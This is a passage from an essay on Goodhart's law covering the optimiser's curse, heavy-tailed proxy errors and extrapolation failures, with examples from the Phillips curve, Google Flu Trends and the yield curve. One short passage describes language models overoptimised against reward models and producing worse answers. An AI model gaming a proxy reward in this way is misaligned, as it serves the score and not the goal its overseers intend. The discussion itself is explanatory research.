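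When Lubik and Surico allowed for this, the tests detected the change. The artificial data prove only that the tests can miss a change, because the model that produced the data assumes forward-looking behaviour. More importantly, the same correction also revealed instability in actual American data, so some of the earlier findings of stability probably came from weak tests. Others may still hold, and the size of the effect still has to be checked equation by equation.

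### Deep parameters

Many economists responded to Lucas by looking for "deep" parameters, which describe people's preferences and firms' technology, hoping that policy would not affect them. Central banks now use large models built on such parameters. But a firm's technology can also respond to policy. If a tax makes energy expensive for long enough, engineers will develop machines that use less of it.

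In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008) estimated such a model on 184 quarters of American data and let some of its parameters change over time. The parameters for how slowly firms and households adjust prices and wages changed with inflation, and prices and wages were less rigid when inflation was high. This makes sense, because a firm that leaves its prices alone for a year loses little when inflation is 2% and a great deal when it is 12%. But it means that a supposedly fixed feature of the model depends on inflation, which monetary policy controls.

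They acknowledged that the short sample made their estimates imprecise, and that changes in the size of the economy's random shocks, which they assumed was constant, could have looked like changes in the parameters. A parameter can also appear to drift because the model is wrong. In one of their examples, people's patience never changes, but an economist who models the whole population as a single household that lives for ever will get an estimate of patience that changes with the country's age structure.

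Haavelmo had expected something like this. Any set of relations might follow from a more basic set that holds under more kinds of change, so there is no guarantee of ever finding the most basic one. For a policymaker, it may be enough that a relation would hold under the particular change being considered.

### The Phillips curve before and after 2021

By the late 2010s the Phillips curve looked almost flat in many countries, and some economists wondered whether it had disappeared. McLeay and Tenreyro (2019), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, showed that successful policy could make it look flat. A driver who keeps to exactly 50 miles an hour in hilly country presses the pedal harder going uphill and eases off going down. A record of the trip would show the pedal moving a lot and the speed staying constant, so the pedal would seem to have no effect. Similarly,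 a good central bank tries to raise inflation when the economy is weak and lower it when the economy is overheating, which hides the curve in the data. A government that took the flat curve as evidence that it could safely let the economy overheat would be making the mistake Lucas described.

Simone Lenzu of the New York Fed offers a further explanation in *Anatomy (not Autopsy) of the Phillips Curve* (2026), based on joint research with three other economists. Economists usually measure pressure on prices by the output gap, which is how far the economy's production is from its normal level. But firms set prices according to their costs, and the output gap is a poor proxy for those costs. In data on Belgian manufacturers, the relation between costs and inflation was three to ten times as steep as the usual estimates based on output or unemployment. Changes in costs accounted for about 70%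 of the movement in the manufacturers' prices. The result comes from one sector of a small country and may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that a relation can look weak because one of its variables is poorly measured.

Inflation then surged around the world in 2021 and 2022. Bernanke and Blanchard recount that many forecasters, including those at the Federal Reserve, had expected any inflationary pressure from American government spending to come mainly through the labour market. Their study, *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2025), found that most of the American surge came from shocks that raised prices directly, for a given level of wages. Tight labour markets mattered less at first, but their effects lasted longer. Unemployment alone would therefore have been a poor guide to inflation in these years, even if the Phillips curve had been stable.

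Economists still disagree about whether the Phillips curve was stable. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Australian Economy Digest* (2026) reviews the two main positions. One is that the curve had always been steep at low unemployment, and the economy had moved to that part of it. The other is that people came to expect more inflation, which shifted the whole curve up, as Friedman and Phelps would have predicted. In American data, the curve looks bent if economists control for professional forecasters' expectations, but most of the bend disappears if they use households' expectations instead. Evidence of a bend is stronger for Australia and the euro area. Beschin, Paredes and colleagues (2026), in *What regional data tell us about the euro area Phillips curve*, used regional data from 11 countries between 1999 and 2023 and found that inflation responded only modestly to how weak or strong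 the economy was, and that expectations largely shaped the relationship.

The answer matters for policy. If the economy is on a steep part of the curve, a central bank can lower inflation with little loss of jobs. If expectations have risen, the loss of jobs depends largely on whether people believe that inflation will fall.

A third possibility is that firms changed how they set prices. Studies in several countries, including the United States, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland, found that firms changed prices much more often when inflation was high, so they passed on cost increases sooner. This pattern, which Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez had also found in older American data, is hard to reconcile with models that treat the frequency of price changes as fixed. The RBA review includes an estimate that changes in price-setting could account for up to 1.3 percentage points of Australia's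 inflation after the pandemic. The bank's main Phillips curve models allow for a bend at low unemployment, but do not explicitly include more frequent repricing by firms.

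## Why do the highest scorers on a proxy disappoint?

The Phillips curve shifted because people reacted to policy. A proxy can also disappoint when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a school gives a surprise test and awards scholarships to the top scorers. The pupils had no reason to cram and no chance to cheat, but the winners will still know less, on average, than their marks suggest.

Write the proxy as

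M = G + error

where the error is everything that affects the score apart from the goal, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep. Suppose that the goal and the error are independent, and that each follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A pupil who scores 3 then has an expected goal value of 1.5. The goal and the error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the score. Only about one in 60 of the pupils who score 3 has a goal value of 3 or more.

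In general, when both are normal and independent,

E(G | M = m) = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

The left side is the average goal value of the cases that score m. With a more accurate test, whose error has a variance of 1/4, the fraction is 0.8, so cases that score 3 have an average goal value of 2.4.

The fraction depends on the group as well as the test. On the 40-word vocabulary test described earlier, luck typically moves the estimate by about 750 words either way. Across the whole school, where vocabularies have a standard deviation of 2,000 words, the fraction is about 0.88, so a pupil whose estimate is 2,000 words above average probably knows about 1,750 more words than average. In the class of similar pupils, where the standard deviation is 300 words, the fraction is only about 0.14, so a pupil whose estimate is 1,000 words above the class average probably knows only about 140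 more words than that average.

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If the pupils who scored 3 take another test of the same quality, their luck will be different and they will average 1.5, although they have forgotten nothing. Those who scored −3 will average −1.5. A school that gives extra lessons to its lowest scorers will therefore see their marks rise even if the lessons are useless.

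Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect regressional Goodhart, and say that only an exact measure avoids it. Selection still works, though, since the pupils who score 3 average 1.5 on the goal, compared with 0 for the whole school.

### Why the top scorer is rarely the best

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) notes that good tennis players serve fast, but that the players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best of their time. Similarly, *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) discusses data in which the person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip.

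Perhaps a player who concentrates on serving neglects the rest of the game. Lewis thought such trade-offs were common, but doubted they could explain a pattern that appears almost everywhere. A more general explanation is that there are far more people slightly below the top than at it.

In Lewis's example, wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 are 3 above. The ten are richer on average. But about 11 of the 500 will also be at least 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, so their scores on the two traits add up to 5 or more, while a typical member of the ten has a total of 4. The richest person will therefore probably come from the 500.

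The same thing happens with test scores. When a score is the sum of the goal value and an error, both normal with variance 1, the highest goal value among ten pupils averages 1.54. The top scorer of the ten has an average score of 2.18 and an average goal value of 1.09. Among 1,000 pupils, the highest goal value averages 3.24, while the top scorer has an average score of 4.58 and an average goal value of 2.29. In a larger pool, the top scorer has a higher goal value on average, but the gap between that pupil's score and goal value is also wider.

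### The optimiser's curse

Anyone who compares uncertain estimates and picks the highest has the same problem. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their main examples. Suppose a company compares three projects that are all worth exactly 0. Its estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the company should expect the project it picks to fall short of its estimate by that much. With ten such projects, it should expect a shortfall of 1.54.

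Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that does not depend on the normal curve. The project the company chooses has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best project, and a true value no higher. Its shortfall is therefore at least as large as the error in the best project's estimate. That error averages zero, so the average shortfall cannot be negative.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the company picks the best one 73% of the time. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these disappointment figures, replacing published ones that a simulation error had made too low (0.22 instead of 0.54 in the first case). Shared errors also weaken the curse. If every plan for an oil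 field relies on the same estimate of how much oil is there, a mistake in that estimate will tend to raise or lower the estimated values of all the plans together, without favouring one of them.

In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that a decision can be good even if the forecast of its results is too optimistic. Gelman had worked on the problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu for plans that contain many small choices. At each choice the planner takes the option that looks better, which adds some over-optimism, so averaging over many choices does not cancel it. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, because the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

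The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, which in the school example means halving the score. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider this kind of Goodhart effect the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"). Smith and Winkler showed that choosing by the adjusted estimates removes the average disappointment, but Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know which probability distributions to use. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, suggests choosing with one proxy and then estimating how good the choice was with a second proxy whose error is independent.

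If all the scores are equally reliable, the adjustment lowers the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, and Garrabrant still advises choosing the highest scorer. But this can be a mistake when some scores are much less reliable than others. A comment in the online forum discussion *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper on such cases, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu's *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

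Suppose half the pupils in a school took a good test, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and half took a poor one, with an error standard deviation of 3. The committee sees only the scores. Pupils who scored 2 have an average goal value of 0.78. Those who scored 4 average only 0.43, because about 99% of them took the poor test. If the committee knew which test each pupil took, it could adjust each test's scores separately and avoid the mistake.

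### Light and heavy tails

Combining a good test with a poor one produces more extreme errors than a single normal curve would. The frequency of these errors makes a large difference when only the very highest scorers are selected.

If the goal and the error are both normal with variance 1, a pupil could score 10 with 5 from each, or with 0 from the goal and 10 from the error. The even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because the normal curve falls so steeply that two fairly large values are much more probable than one very large one.

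Now suppose the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under the normal curve. If the probability density of a large error x is proportional to 1/x³, an error of 10 is only eight times rarer than an error of 5. But a goal value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a goal value of 0. So almost everyone who scores 10 will be an ordinary pupil with a huge error.

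*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of both results for cases where the goal and the error are independent. If the goal has no upper limit and the error's tail is light enough, the average goal value of the selected cases rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, that average eventually returns to what a committee would get by choosing at random.

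El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. In one of their cases, the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, with density proportional to 1/x^β. As the threshold for counting as a top scorer rises, the average goal value among the top scorers first rises and then falls back towards its starting level. During the fall, the correlation becomes negative, so higher scorers in this group tend to have lower goal values.

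This happens because, under a power law, errors above a given size average a fixed multiple of that size, which is 5/3 when β = 3.5. To pass a threshold of 10, a pupil with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and such errors average 16.7. A pupil with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and such errors average 15. Adding the goal value of 1 gives these better pupils an average score of 16, below the worse pupils' 16.7.

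El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how narrowly one can safely select on a proxy when its errors follow a power law. If the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9 across everyone, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to other kinds of error. If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed and the correlation is 0.9, the top 1% of scorers average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the goal.

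A heavy tail in the goal has the opposite effect. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches 1, because extreme scores mostly come from extreme goal values.

### Four outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four things that can happen as the threshold keeps rising.

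| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and goal among those selected | Average goal value of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Can do anything | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Can do anything | Falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" to mean that the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. In their power-law case, the goal only falls back to its average, so it counts as weak under the newer definitions.

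When the goal and the error are both normal, the outcome is benign. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is zero if they are independent. For a high threshold m,

E(G | M > m) ≈ m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Correlation(G, M | M > m) ≈ (a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (m√(ab − c²))

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, these become m/2 and √2/m. At a threshold of 10, the average goal value is about 5 and the correlation about 0.14. The correlation is 0.71 across all pupils and 0.31 among those who score above 3. The 0.31 comes from an exact calculation, because the formula is too inaccurate at such a low threshold.

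The correlation falls because the selected pupils have nearly the same score. Above a threshold of 3, scores have a standard deviation of less than 0.5, but pupils with identical scores still differ on the goal by more than that. So the scores are a poor guide to which of them is the best scholar, although raising the threshold would still select better scholars. The fall is slow, and only about one pupil in a trillion would score above 10.

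Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome is quite different. The goal follows an exponential distribution, with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. The error follows a power law and depends on the goal, so that cases with low goal values tend to have large errors. For a high threshold,

E(G | M > m) ≈ (η/m)^(β − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and β is the power in the power law. With η = 1 and β = 3, this is 1/m². At a threshold of 20, the average goal value is 0.0025, compared with 1 for the whole population. Such a threshold is not absurdly high, since about one case in 400 passes it. Milder selection works well in the same model. A threshold of 3 admits about a third of the cases, and they have an average goal value of about 1.6.

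A lighter tail makes large errors rarer, but it also makes the average goal value eventually fall faster. With β = 4, the average shrinks as 1/m³. In this model a large error becomes likely only when the goal value is very small, and the lighter the tail, the smaller the goal value has to be.

### When the error depends on the goal

Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that if the error in that example were independent of the goal, the average goal value would return to 1 at extreme thresholds. The heavy tail alone would therefore make extreme selection useless, but here selection is harmful because the largest errors belong to the worst cases.

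Dependence between the goal and the error does much less damage when the two are jointly normal. If they have equal variances, the average goal value of those selected is about half the threshold, whatever the covariance. If the goal's variance is 4 and the error's is 1, the average is about 0.8 of the threshold with no covariance, 0.71 with a covariance of 1, and 1 with a covariance of −1. Positive covariance means that good pupils also tend to be lucky, so their scores exaggerate how good they are. The scores also rank the pupils more accurately, so Majka and El-Mhamdi find that positive covariance raises the correlation between proxy and goal while lowering the expected goal value. Selecting for high scores lowers the goal only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than the goal's variance, in which case the proxy and the goal were already negatively correlated before selection.

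Outside the normal case, dependence can cause trouble even if the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normal with variance 1. The proxy is exact for anyone with a goal value below −1 or above 1, but for those in between it has an error with a standard deviation of 2. At a high threshold, nearly all of those selected are lucky people from the middle. Their average goal value can never exceed 1, however high the threshold. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because people near the upper end of the middle group need less luck to pass.)

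El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the average goal value falls without limit. The error has the same average and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal value is lower. Checking only the average and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The measure of user satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best measured satisfaction scored 61,099, but its true satisfaction was only 986, while another version would have achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer it as strong evidence about real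 systems, but it shows that choosing the highest scorer on a proxy can give a very poor result even when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8.

None of these results shows how common the harmful kinds of dependence are. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong outcome is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, because the milder outcomes require narrow conditions. But the examples of strong outcomes also rest on particular assumptions, so the theorems cannot establish a default without measurements of how the errors behave. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that grade language models' answers. The distributions of grades looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. They suspect that the errors are not independent of the goal, which could explain why experiments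 have still found that optimising too hard for such grades makes the answers worse.

### Should regression to the mean count as Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019), a forum post, objects to counting the regressional effect as a form of Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if taller players are better on average all the way up, it is no worse a guide among very tall people than among shorter people. Choosing by an imperfect measure gives an imperfect result, which is obvious even to people who have never heard of Goodhart. The post proposes keeping the name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable error.

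The regressional effect can still fit Manheim and Garrabrant's broader definition, which covers any collapse of the relationship through optimisation. If the relationship is measured by correlation, it does weaken, from 0.71 among all pupils to 0.31 among those who score above 3. According to the forum post, correlations do usually fall in a narrower range, but Garrabrant probably did not have this in mind. In a reply, Manheim says that the joint paper more clearly explains the connection to the tails coming apart. But in *Goodhart Taxonomy* Garrabrant had already named adversarial behaviour, not the regressional effect, as the main mechanism behind the original law.

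The objection is right about the history and about the normal case, where pupils who score 3 have an average goal value of 1.5 whether or not the school selects anyone. A school that knows this can predict the disappointment exactly. But the objection assumes that a higher score always means a higher goal value on average. When that assumption is false, selection can fail even if nobody reacts to it. In the school with two tests, more marks mean more learning among pupils with ordinary scores, but a committee that relied on this experience would be wrong to prefer the pupils who scored 4 to those who scored 2.

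## Why does a straight line fail outside the range where it was fitted?

Luck misled the scholarship committee at the school with two tests. Even without luck, a proxy can fail at high values if its relation to the goal is curved and people have seen only a short part of the curve.

Most smooth curves look straight over a short stretch. Near any point x₀, a smooth function is approximately

G(x) ≈ G(x₀) + G′(x₀)(x − x₀) + ½G″(x₀)(x − x₀)²

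The first two terms make a straight line, and the third adds the bend. The bend grows with the square of the distance from x₀, so at ten times the distance it is about a hundred times as large. A line may therefore fit very well over a narrow range of data but have a large error further out.

### A curve that looks like a line

Suppose that x hours a week of practice tests raise a pupil's learning by 10x − x² points. Practice helps at first, but each extra hour takes more away from ordinary lessons. The schools in the data all give between 0 and 2 hours, spread evenly over that range. The best-fitting line is 8x + 2/3, and its R², the share of the variation it explains, is about 0.996. Within the data, the line is never off by more than two-thirds of a point, while the gains range from 0 to 16 points.

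| Hours of practice | Gain predicted by the line | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 9 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16 |
| 3 | 24.7 | 21 |
| 5 | 40.7 | 25 |
| 10 | 80.7 | 0 |

The true gain peaks at 25 points, with 5 hours of practice. Each extra hour beyond that reduces the gain, but the line still predicts an increase of 8 points. At 10 hours, it predicts a gain of about 81 points, while the true gain is 0. A ministry could make this mistake without changing any school's timetable. If a few schools already gave 10 hours of practice, a ministry that selected schools by hours of practice would choose them as the best.

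The ministry could not have detected this problem from the high R², which measures only how well the line fits between 0 and 2 hours. If the true gain were 6x + x², which bends upwards, the best line would be 8x − 2/3 and R² would be exactly the same, but the true gain at 10 hours would be 160, about twice the prediction. A line that fits its data better can even give a worse forecast. With data from the original curve between 0 and 1 hour only, R² rises to 0.999 and the predicted gain at 10 hours rises to 90. With data from 0 to 10 hours, the best line is flat and R² is 0.

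If the measurements are exact, a careful analyst can detect the bend by plotting the line's errors, which show that the line is too high at both ends and too low in the middle. Random error can hide this pattern. Suppose there are 20 schools, evenly spaced across the fitted range, and each measured gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. R² is still about 0.95, and a standard test for a bend will miss it about three times in four. Even an analyst who correctly fits a curve of the form a + bx + cx² to these 20 schools will typically be wrong by about 55 points at 10 hours, because a small error in c produces a large error in predictions that far outside the fitted range.

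### A model that is too simple, or a relation that differs

Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, and they divide it into two cases.

In *model insufficiency*, the same relation holds everywhere, but the model of it is too simple. The practice-test curve is an example. People may have had too few observations to find the true shape, or may have preferred a simple formula because the terms they left out were small in the data. Selecting for extreme values then leads to cases where those terms are large.

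In a *change in regime*, the relation itself changes in the extreme region. Suppose the gain really is 8 points an hour up to 4 hours, but any school that goes beyond 4 has to cancel its science lessons, and gains drop sharply. Data from 0 to 2 hours would lie exactly on a line and give no sign of the drop. In Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, the relation between wind and height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. The measurement can also be at fault, since an instrument may give readings that are too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Crowds can also have such thresholds, where a few more people joining in sets off many others.

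More accurate data from the range where the line was fitted might in principle reveal a curve that the line missed, but not a break outside that range. To find out about such a break, researchers have to collect data there or understand the system well enough to expect it.

Both cases involve a shift in the inputs, which machine-learning researchers call *covariate shift*. Schools start giving 10 hours instead of 2, but any given number of hours still brings the same gain. In a *concept shift*, the relation itself changes, so the same input leads to a different outcome. If a new curriculum made practice tests less relevant, an hour that used to bring 9 points might bring only 4. The British banking reform of 1971 caused a concept shift in the demand for broad money.

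One way to tell them apart is to check the old model on familiar inputs. If it still works at 1 hour and fails only at 10, the inputs have moved, but if it also fails at 1 hour, the relation has changed. But the answer can depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose the benefit of practice has always depended on how good the teachers are, and the teachers get worse. The relation has changed in a model with hours alone, while in a model that also includes teaching quality, the relation is the same and an input has moved.

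### Dunbar's number

In the early 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tended to live in larger groups. He fitted a line to the data for other primates, extended it to the human brain, and concluded that people can maintain about 150 stable relationships. His exact figure was 148, and *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, a genetics paper that uses this figure, gives its 95% interval as 100 to 230.

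Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the exercise with larger datasets. They used methods that allow for family resemblance between species, since two closely related monkeys are not two independent pieces of evidence. Four of their models use the neocortex, with data on 71 species:

| Method | Measure of the brain | Estimated human group | 95% interval |
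|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Neocortex and rest of brain, entered separately | 69.2 | 3.8 to 292.0 |
| Bayesian | Ratio of neocortex to rest of brain | 108.6 | 4.6 to 520.0 |
| Least squares | Neocortex and rest of brain, entered separately | 16.4 | 2.1 to 127.7 |
| Least squares | Ratio of neocortex to rest of brain | 42.0 | 5.2 to 336.3 |

Lindenfors and colleagues consider the model in the top row the best test of Dunbar's idea. Its interval runs from the size of a small family to that of a fair-sized primary school. One of their supplementary models gave an estimate of 134, close to Dunbar's 150, but its interval ran from 7.0 to 583.2. They also point out that a regression line gives an average, whereas people quote Dunbar's number as an upper limit. The Swedish Tax Authority, for example, reorganised its offices to stay below 150 people.

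Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they are valid only if the relation among other primates also holds for humans. Lindenfors and colleagues doubt that it does, because human brains work differently from those of other primates, and people have customs and institutions that help them manage many relationships. Much research on other primates also explains group size mainly by food, predators and mating rather than by the brain.

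Supporters of the number rely on observations of people as well as the line. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, a review from 2020, lists personal network sizes estimated from Christmas card lists, wedding guest lists, phone calls, emails and Facebook, which average 153.6 with a standard deviation of 46.0. A 2025 review, *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, still derives a figure of about 150 from the primate data and cites human groups in support. Lindenfors and colleagues reply that other researchers have found human group sizes that vary widely. A Christmas card list and a list of Facebook friends also measure different things, so some of the agreement may come from the choice of what to count.

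Evidence that 150 is about right has to come from these studies of people, because the line fitted to other primates is compatible with almost any answer. Humans have a relatively larger neocortex than any other primate, so the extrapolation certainly uses the line outside the range where it was fitted. Researchers dispute whether the relation between neocortex size and group size also changes for humans, and data on other primates cannot settle that.

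### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google began using search queries to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with a flu-like illness. Its estimates took about a day, while the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two.

Google's engineers compared each of the 50 million most common searches with the official figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. According to *Social media*, a review of new methods for tracking outbreaks, the resulting model was a straight line relating the log odds of a doctor's visit being for flu-like illness to the log odds of a search being about flu. With 50 million candidates, some were bound to match by accident, and the developers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is popular in the same months as flu.

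*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of Google Flu Trends estimates with the official figures. The national R² was 0.91 in the period used to fit the original model but 0.64 once that model was in use. For New York, it fell from 0.89 to 0.03.

Most of the error came in the spring of 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 flu spread through the United States. Google's national estimates stayed below the normal level for the time of year and implied about 3% of the extra illness in the official figures. In New York City, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in the worst week, while the model's highest estimate was 1.4%.

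Yet the national R² over these same weeks was 0.91. Searches rose and fell in step with illness, but by far too little. In New York City the slope between the estimates and the official figures was 0.05, when it should have been 1. R² can be high even when the data follow a completely different line from the original one. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation by Google and CDC staff, had concluded that the original model performed well during the pandemic. Olson and colleagues object that simple correlations were an inadequate test.

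Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. It then tracked the autumn wave well at the national level, but in the winter of 2012–13 it overestimated illness, after underestimating it before. Its estimates peaked at 10.6% of visits, compared with an official peak of 6.1%, and implied 2.68 times as much extra illness as the official figures, although R² for that season was 0.90.

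The model failed in 2009 mainly because the relation between searches and illness changed. Searches were at familiar levels, but those levels now went with far more illness. Olson and colleagues note that the outbreak came out of season and affected unusually young people, unlike any outbreak in the years used for fitting. Some of the 45 searches had probably been tracking winter as much as flu, which would mean the model was also too simple.

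The cause of the later overestimates is less certain, partly because Google never published the search terms. Olson and colleagues suggest that news coverage changed how people searched and when they saw a doctor. But the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, a long time for a media scare to last. Google also began suggesting related searches in 2011, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Changes like these could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Either explanation implies that the relation between searches and flu had changed, which could happen without anyone manipulating the searches.

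*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) argues that critics judged the system too harshly. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports arrive, so Kandula and Shaman compared Google's estimates with the figures officials would have had at the time. Outside the 2012–13 season, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures. They then corrected each new estimate using official figures and Google's estimates from the previous three weeks. This reduced the error by 89% in 2012–13 (the abstract gives 80%) and by 44% in the other seasons. In those other seasons, the corrected estimates were on average more accurate than the CDC's first figures.

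This is a good defence of search data as a supplement to official surveillance, which is how Google had presented them, but a weaker defence of the original line, because the correction works only while somebody keeps collecting the official figures. Kandula and Shaman also tested the correction from the 2010–11 season onwards, so their results do not show whether it would have detected the wave of spring 2009. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

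### The yield curve after 2022

Governments usually pay a higher interest rate on long loans than on short ones. The *yield curve* shows the rate for each length of loan, and economists summarise its slope with the term spread, often the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate. When the spread is negative, the curve is called inverted.

Yield-curve inversions had an excellent record of signalling recessions. The San Francisco Fed's *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve*, published in 2018, used the gap between ten-year and one-year rates. A rule that predicted a recession within two years of an inversion had caught all nine American recessions since 1955, with one false alarm in the mid-1960s. Phillips (2026), in *Why the Treasury yield curve is important*, reports that the signal based on ten-year and three-month rates was right eight times out of eight between 1969 and 2020.

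There are several theories of why an inverted yield curve predicted recessions. In one that Phillips describes, banks borrow at short-term rates and lend at long-term ones, so an inversion removes their profit on new loans, and less lending slows the economy. In another, long-term rates fall when investors expect a weak economy and lower interest rates, so the inversion reflects a coming recession without causing it. Bauer and Mertens warned in *Information in the Yield Curve about Future Recessions* (2018) that the correlation could not identify cause and effect.

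In July 2022 the ten-year rate fell below the two-year rate and stayed there for about 26 months. Earlier recessions had begun 11 to 23 months after this warning, so economists at the Canadian bank BMO calculated that one should have started between December 2023 and June 2024. The ten-year rate also fell below the three-month rate at the end of October 2022. By May 2023 that gap exceeded 1.8 percentage points, the widest since 1981, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. The curve became positive again only in December 2024, and no recession followed.

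*The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (Chinn, 2026) fits a model with the term spread and the short-term interest rate to data from 1960 to 2018. With a 33% probability threshold, the model predicts every recession since 1960 except the pandemic one, which Chinn sets aside as untypical, but it also predicts one for 2024. When refitted with the recent data added, the model misses the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, and still predicts one for 2024.

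The data since 1960 include an inversion as deep as this one, so the failure was not simply a case of extending a line too far. Chinn lists several other explanations in *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), based on a paper with Laurent Ferrara. The relation may have changed since 2020, the model may have lacked a variable, or the economy may have avoided a recession by luck.

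Luck is hard to rule out with so few recessions. A signal that is right nine times in ten has a 43% chance of being right eight times in a row, so the perfect record did not show that the signal was infallible.

Chinn and Ferrara favour the explanation that the model lacks a variable, the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that households and firms spend on interest and repayments. On American data, the spread alone gives a pseudo-R² (the equivalent of R² for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.33 before 2020 and 0.26 over the full period. Adding the debt service ratio raises the full-period figure to 0.57 and removes the false alarm. Adjusting for the extra return that investors demand on long-term bonds makes little difference. Adding expected unemployment lowers the estimated risk for 2024 but makes the model miss the recession of 2008–09.

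The debt explanation is less likely to be a product of hindsight because other economists had proposed the variable before the inversion, and Chinn reports that a model with debt, fitted only to data from before 2020, would not have predicted a recession in 2024. If this is right, the spread's link to recessions had always depended on how much people owed, and a model with both variables did not need a new relation.

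Evidence from other countries is mixed. Chen's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?* fits models for eight countries to data up to 2021 and tests them on 2022 to early 2026. Adding debt service improved the forecasts in Canada, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States, but made them worse in France, Germany and Japan. Chinn and Ferrara had found that it helped in Germany too. Coe and Vahey's *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions* finds that the spread still forecasts relatively well at longer horizons, but its evaluation ends in 2023, before the missing recession was overdue.

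Economists still disagree about whether the relation changed, always lacked a variable, or was simply wrong for the first time in decades. One version of the signal may soon be tested again. On 1 December 2026 the ten-year rate was only 0.19 percentage points above the two-year rate, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10Y-2Y Treasury Spread Narrows to +19 Basis Points, Raising Recession Signal Risk* (2026). The gap between ten-year and three-month rates, which has the better record, had widened to about 1 percentage point by late September.

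## What happens to the things a proxy leaves out?

In the practice-test example, the extra hours of practice took time from ordinary lessons because a school week has a fixed length and the proxy, hours of practice, did not include those lessons. This happened even though nobody had decided that the lessons were worthless.

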